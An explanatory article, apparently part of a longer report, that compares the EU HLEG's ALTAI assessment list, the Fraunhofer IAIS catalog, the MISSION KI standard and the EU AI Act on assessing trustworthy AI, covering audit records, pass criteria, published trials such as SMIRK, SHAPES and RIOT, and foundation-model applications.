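In the simplest kind of assessment, an expert reads the developer's documentation and judges whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate. This means relying on tests that the developer designed and ran. The expert can instead run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say provides more assurance. For the credit-scoring system, the expert might use loan applications that the bank did not select.

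### Auditability

The catalog's risk area on auditability covers the records that an outside auditor would need. If a customer complains about a loan that a bank refused a year ago, an auditor reconstructing the decision would need the customer's data as the system received it, the output, and the version of the model that the bank was using that day. The catalog's measures include storing all of these, archiving the training and test data, recording the exact versions of software libraries, and tracking which data the team used each time it retrained the model. If the system involves chance, the team may also need to store the random seed, a starting number that lets someone repeat the calculation.

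The bank decides what it needs to reproduce and for how long, so it does not have to keep every record forever. It sets and justifies the criteria for these decisions. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that the records may conflict with data protection if they contain personal information, and with security if they help attackers.

Auditability belongs to the transparency dimension, so a low transparency rating affects record-keeping as well as explanations. The catalog's example of facial recognition at a door rates transparency low because a list of facial features would not help a guard correct a mistake. That is a good reason not to require explanations, but after a burglary, investigators would still want records of whom the system let in and which version was running. A careful team might therefore rate transparency higher, since the dimension also includes traceability, but the example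 does not mention this. The chapters on other dimensions would still require some documentation, particularly of reliability tests.

The HLEG treats auditability as part of accountability. The European Commission's web page about the guidelines, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, emphasises its role "especially in critical applications". According to Inside Global Tech, the HLEG asks in ALTAI whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether the organisation has made auditing easier, for instance by making the system's development and training data sources traceable and by logging its processes, outcomes, and positive and negative impact. Including impact makes these logs broader than the technical records in the catalog.

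A bank could answer "yes" to both questions without saying what it stores. The catalog would give the auditor much more to examine, although Poretschkin and colleagues do not require an outside audit.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) never intended ALTAI's results to serve as proof. It describes them as "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement", and in a disclaimer it rejects liability for any losses from relying on them. The pilot list already contained a similar warning. Ethics Guides' *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the HLEG's statement that following that list was not evidence of legal compliance.

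### The final judgement

Once the team has assessed each dimension, it has to decide whether the application as a whole is trustworthy. The rules depend on the worst risk that remains in any dimension with a medium or high protection level:

- If any remaining risk is unacceptable, the application is not trustworthy.
- If all remaining risks are negligible, it is trustworthy.
- If some risks are acceptable but not negligible, it can be trustworthy only if the team plausibly shows that they are unavoidable because of conflicts between dimensions.

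The third rule is surprisingly strict. The team's objective in each risk area is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the application can fail even if the team meets every objective. It fails if any remaining risk is more than negligible, unless that risk results from a conflict between dimensions. A team could not justify leaving a small risk in place on the grounds that removing it would cost too much. In practice, teams may be tempted to call such risks negligible.

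In credit scoring, several goals may conflict. Using more information about applicants may make predictions more accurate but reduces privacy. Letting staff override decisions gives people more control but could make manipulation easier. Poretschkin and colleagues want someone in the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. They cite ALTAI a second time here, for suggesting an AI ethics review board.

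The HLEG also accepts trade-offs, but not for every right. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (greentfrapp, 2019) notes that the guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and rule out weighing them against other goals. The catalog's final rules do not list such rights. The ban on unacceptable risks could have the same effect, but only if the team recognises a violation of dignity as unacceptable.

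This leaves assessors considerable room to disagree. Suppose a bank wants its credit-scoring system to classify at least 90% of past loans correctly. A neural network reaches 91%, but the bank chooses a simple model that reaches 88% because staff can understand it. One assessor might accept the shortfall for the sake of transparency. Another might argue that existing methods could explain the neural network well enough, so the shortfall was avoidable and the application is not trustworthy. Both could cite the catalog, which says that a loss of performance may be acceptable in credit scoring but also lists methods for explaining complex models.

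This is awkward for a catalog that, according to Pinkwart's foreword, should make "reproducible and standardized assessment procedures" possible. Poretschkin and colleagues have a good reason not to set universal thresholds, but it does not rule out thresholds for particular uses. The German roadmap for AI standards already recommends different minimum scores for translating different kinds of text, and a regulator or standards body could set similar limits for credit scoring. Assessors might still disagree about trade-offs, but the bank would no longer choose its own pass mark.

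## 2021–2026: Experience of use and the standards that followed

Several teams have published trials of ALTAI, mostly on systems they were building themselves. Fewer trials of the catalog have been published. None applied both to the same system, so there is no direct evidence of which uncovers more problems.

### ALTAI on a braking system

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. SMIRK was unfinished, so the authors imagined a "Company X" that would develop it and sell it to a carmaker. Two of them drafted the assessment, two more joined them to refine it from an ethical perspective, and four from industry then reviewed it.

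They found most of ALTAI applicable. They left out the questions on accessibility and on communicating with users because the carmaker designs the dashboard. They also left out every question on society and the environment, arguing that a driver-assistance system has only a marginal, indirect effect on either. The remaining questions were close to the catalog's six dimensions. ALTAI covers more than the catalog, but a team can narrow it by deciding that some questions do not apply.

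Borg and colleagues' decision to leave out redress is harder to defend. They argued that the driver remains responsible for the car. But SMIRK gives the driver no procedure for aborting unnecessary braking, which they had identified as the main hazard because it could cause a rear-end collision.

They also complained that the HLEG requires a definition of fairness without suggesting any. Company X defined fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that gives privileged groups a systematic advantage. It planned to test for bias with an IBM toolkit, but Borg and colleagues did not say how large a difference in detection rates between, say, adults and children would be acceptable. The catalog would have required them to set that limit.

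The study recommends versions of ALTAI for different stages of development, versions for different industries, and a clearer structure with less repetition and a unique identifier for every question. The catalog, published four months later, included identifiers. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, but the evidence is weak because much of the assessment describes what an imaginary company would do.

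### ALTAI in health care and industry

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) covers three pilots in SHAPES, an EU project on health technology for people over 60. The pilots concerned neurodegenerative diseases, physical rehabilitation at home and the exchange of health data across borders. The leader of each pilot completed the web version of ALTAI, and the researchers discussed the results with the pilot's partners in a workshop.

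The tool produced 43 recommendations on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, more than on any other requirement. They included making information accessible to people who use assistive technology and consulting affected communities on how to define fairness. The catalog has little on either, so the HLEG's broader list was useful here.

The advice on the environment was less useful. The tool told all three pilots to reduce their system's environmental impact and to enter competitions for AI solutions to the problem. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports that the developers of AgeX, which estimates age from dental X-rays, drew almost the same lesson from their own ALTAI assessment. Such general advice does not help a team work out how much electricity its system uses or whether that is too much.

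The tool's scores can also conflict with its recommendations. The SHAPES pilots scored worst on technical robustness and safety, yet two of the three received no recommendations on it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* similarly reports that an industrial system scored lower on human agency and societal well-being but received no advice on either. This is probably because teams rate their own compliance, from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), while the recommendations depend on their other answers. A self-critical team can therefore get a low score without getting advice on how to raise it.

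The SHAPES partners called the tool reliable and easy to use. But only one person per pilot filled it in, rather than the mixed team the HLEG recommends, so the study could not show whether a colleague would have given the same answers.

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) reviewed ALTAI as a whole in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They praised its breadth, its practical recommendations and the way it turns a review of governance into numbers. The last point seems too generous, given that teams choose the numbers themselves. The reviewers also found several weaknesses:

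- ALTAI takes no account of risk, so software that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software that controls the flight.
- The score ignores the fundamental rights assessment, even if a system fails it.
- Start-ups and companies that are only experimenting with AI may get low scores that are reasonable for their stage, which could discourage them from publishing the results.
- Companies assess themselves and cannot compare their results with those of similar companies.

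The catalog's protection levels address risk, and an outside assessor can check a company's work. Companies are still hard to compare, because each team sets its own limits.

### An independent trial of the catalog

Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* reports successful tests of the catalog in "numerous pilot projects", without naming the companies. It describes independent certification as a goal. The most detailed independent trial ended without a certificate.

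For that trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald chose RIOT, an art installation in which a film's plot changes with the viewer's facial expression (*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, 2025). A webcam photographs the viewer, and a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The researchers, based in Graz, worked from public code, articles and videos. The developers were no longer working on the project, but the lead developer answered some questions. Nobody had published which model the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was an unmodified one from the open-source toolkit EmoPy.

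They rated transparency and safety and security as low and the other four dimensions as medium, then examined two of the four:

- **Reliability:** The system worked well enough for its purpose, but the documentation was incomplete and there were no robustness tests. It could pass after improvements.
- **Fairness:** The developers had not defined a fairness metric or identified the groups at risk. The system could not pass without major changes.

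The system failed because nobody had shown that it was fair. Autischer and colleagues did not compare its error rates between groups, so they did not show that it discriminates.

The trial also exposed a problem with the protection levels. The low rating for transparency would have let the team skip the catalog's checks on record-keeping, but missing records were one of the main obstacles.

The levels are also a poor guide to a system's legal status. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025), a shorter version of the study, notes that emotion recognition is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, but RIOT rated no higher than medium on any dimension. Both classifications can be right, because the Act classifies whole areas of use, and an interactive film like RIOT can do little damage.

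The researchers found the catalog thorough but slow to use. Some questions were nearly identical, and the catalog gave little guidance on how to answer them. It was almost unusable for code-only projects, because assessors examine documentation and not code. The researchers liked the overview of the system's life cycle and the clear separation between the model and the software around it.

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, had already called the catalog the most comprehensive guideline they knew but cumbersome to use. Most of them worked at two other Fraunhofer institutes, and one co-author was from Audi. They pointed out that a developer who wants to check every measure for the data has to consult all six dimensions. They proposed four short forms covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, in the order in which developers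 work. The difficulty they described follows from the 2019 decision to fit each dimension to an individual specialist, which helps a data protection officer more than a developer preparing a data set.

### Applications built on foundation models

The catalog came out before ChatGPT made foundation models widely known. These are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from IAIS, give three reasons why they are harder to assess:

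- Developers of a self-driving car can describe the roads and weather it has to handle and test it systematically. Nobody can do the same for everything a person might type into a chatbot.
- The possible damage depends on the use, and a foundation model has too many uses for anyone to analyse them all.
- The company building the application often depends on a model from another provider, which is far more complex than ordinary bought-in software.

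Their solution is to keep testing the application, which they compare to running the same tests on software whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The team defines the application's task, analyses its risks and chooses metrics. It then selects a foundation model, chooses data for development and testing, builds and tests the application, and monitors it in use. Published benchmarks can help the team compare models, but it still needs tests for its own application. For example, a bank whose chatbot answers questions about loans would have to test it on such questions, however well the model did on general benchmarks.

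The new procedure partly fills the catalog's gap on applications with several AI components. It makes the choice of an outside model a separate step and includes that model's risks in the analysis of the application. But the bank still cannot verify the model, and Mock, Schmidt and colleagues expect that verification will require pressure on providers from regulators or the market.

### AI in operation

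An assessment before release can cover only a company's plans for running a system. IAIS addressed this limit in a white paper funded by Zertifizierte KI. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026) builds the checks into the whole process of developing and running a system.

They start from machine learning operations (MLOps), an established way of working in which developers use what they learn from a running system to improve the next version. Their extension has three levels:

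- **Organisation:** The company sets principles, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will accept.
- **Process:** Teams stop at fixed points, called quality gates, to consider quality and risk. They describe their data and record important decisions as they make them.
- **Technology:** Teams test the system and monitor whether it stays within set limits in use.

An assessor could then compare a company's plans with what it did. For instance, if a bank retrained its credit-scoring model, the records should show who approved the change and on what evidence. The organisational level also covers part of what the HLEG called accountability, which the catalog had largely reduced to record-keeping.

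Fink and colleagues describe how BITMARCK, an IT company that works for German health insurers, introduced the method. A BITMARCK employee co-wrote the paper, so the account is useful but is not an independent trial.

Their summary of the six dimensions is stricter than the catalog in one respect. They write that the final decision must always rest with a human, whereas the catalog lets a team justify a system that works without human supervision. They do not explain the difference, which may reflect a change of mind or loose summarising.

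### The MISSION KI standard

MISSION KI, a German government initiative, combined the European and German approaches in a voluntary quality standard published in November 2025. The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, particularly those from start-ups and smaller companies. The partners included IAIS, the consultancy PwC and the electrical engineering association VDE, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

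The standard has six headings, which it calls values. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, explains that they come from the HLEG's Ethics Guidelines. The test criteria draw mainly on the IAIS catalog, VDE SPEC 90012 (an earlier VDE specification) and AIC4 (the BSI's criteria for AI cloud services). The table compares the standard with the two earlier schemes.

| Theme | ALTAI | IAIS catalog | MISSION KI |
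|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Included under fairness | No risk area | Included under non-discrimination |
| Stakeholder participation | Included under fairness | A suggested measure under autonomy | Included under non-discrimination |
| Data quality | Grouped with privacy | Separate from data protection | Grouped with data protection |
| Society and environment | A requirement | No dimension | No value |
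| Redress | Included under accountability | No risk area | No heading |
| Scope | All seven requirements | Depends on protection levels; reliability always included | Depends on protection levels; reliability always included |
| Pass mark | None | Set and justified by the team | Minimum grade for each level |

MISSION KI therefore restored accessibility and participation, but not society, the environment or redress. Its themes are closer to the HLEG's than the catalog's are, but its method of deciding what to examine is much like the catalog's.

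The biggest change is the pass mark. Teams break each value down into criteria, then indicators, then "observables", which they grade from A to D. If the protection level for a criterion is high, the system needs an A. This should make results easier to compare than under the catalog. A good grade can still depend on judgement, because it reflects how well the team has analysed and reduced a risk rather than how much risk remains.

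Companies may assess their own systems, and outside validation is optional. A result applies only to the version tested and becomes invalid if the system's purpose, its implementation or outside conditions change significantly.

### A German specification with familiar headings

The catalog's wording also appears in DIN/TS 92004, a technical specification for identifying and analysing AI risks from DIN, the German standards institute. Its contents page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024) lists "reliability in standard cases", robustness, "intercepting errors at model level" and uncertainty estimation. These are the catalog's four main risk areas for reliability, in the same order. The section on autonomy and control also repeats the catalog's headings on dividing tasks between people and machines and on informing users.

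So much shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the contents page credits neither IAIS nor Zertifizierte KI. The specification also has a section on unwanted bias, which corresponds to the catalog's fairness dimension. It has no separate sections on transparency, security or data protection, so DIN adopted at most half of the catalog's structure.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gave part of the HLEG's work legal force. Fink and colleagues describe the group's idea of trustworthiness as a quality standard that the EU built into the Act. But not all seven requirements became law. Recital 27 lists them as non-binding principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

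Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, have more specific duties. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles covers society or the environment, so on this point the Act is closer to the catalog than to ALTAI. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for the areas of use listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

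The catalog could help a provider write the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires. Poretschkin and colleagues said that the catalog covered points 1, 2, 3 and 5 and part of point 8 of that annex in the 2021 draft. Legislators later inserted a new point 4, so these are now points 1, 2, 3 and 6 and part of point 9. They concern the system's description, development, control, later changes and monitoring after release. The catalog is also well suited to the new point, which requires providers to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. The provider would still have to describe its risk management system, list the standards it applied and include its declaration of conformity.

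Using the catalog does not prove that a system complies with the law, and neither does using ALTAI. Under Article 40 of the Act, only harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal create a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Brajovic and colleagues contrast such standards with guidelines, which are not binding, and class the catalog as a guideline.

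The Act also does not guarantee work for outside assessors, because providers in most of the high-risk areas it lists can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Fink and colleagues' claim that the Act explicitly requires audits to confirm the conformity of high-risk systems is therefore misleading.

One of the planned harmonised standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems must have. DIN published a draft in November 2025. Its contents page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) lists a section on environmental sustainability and an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The catalog leaves both topics largely to the organisation. But the annex is only informative, so a company could follow the standard without consulting anyone in the way the annex describes.
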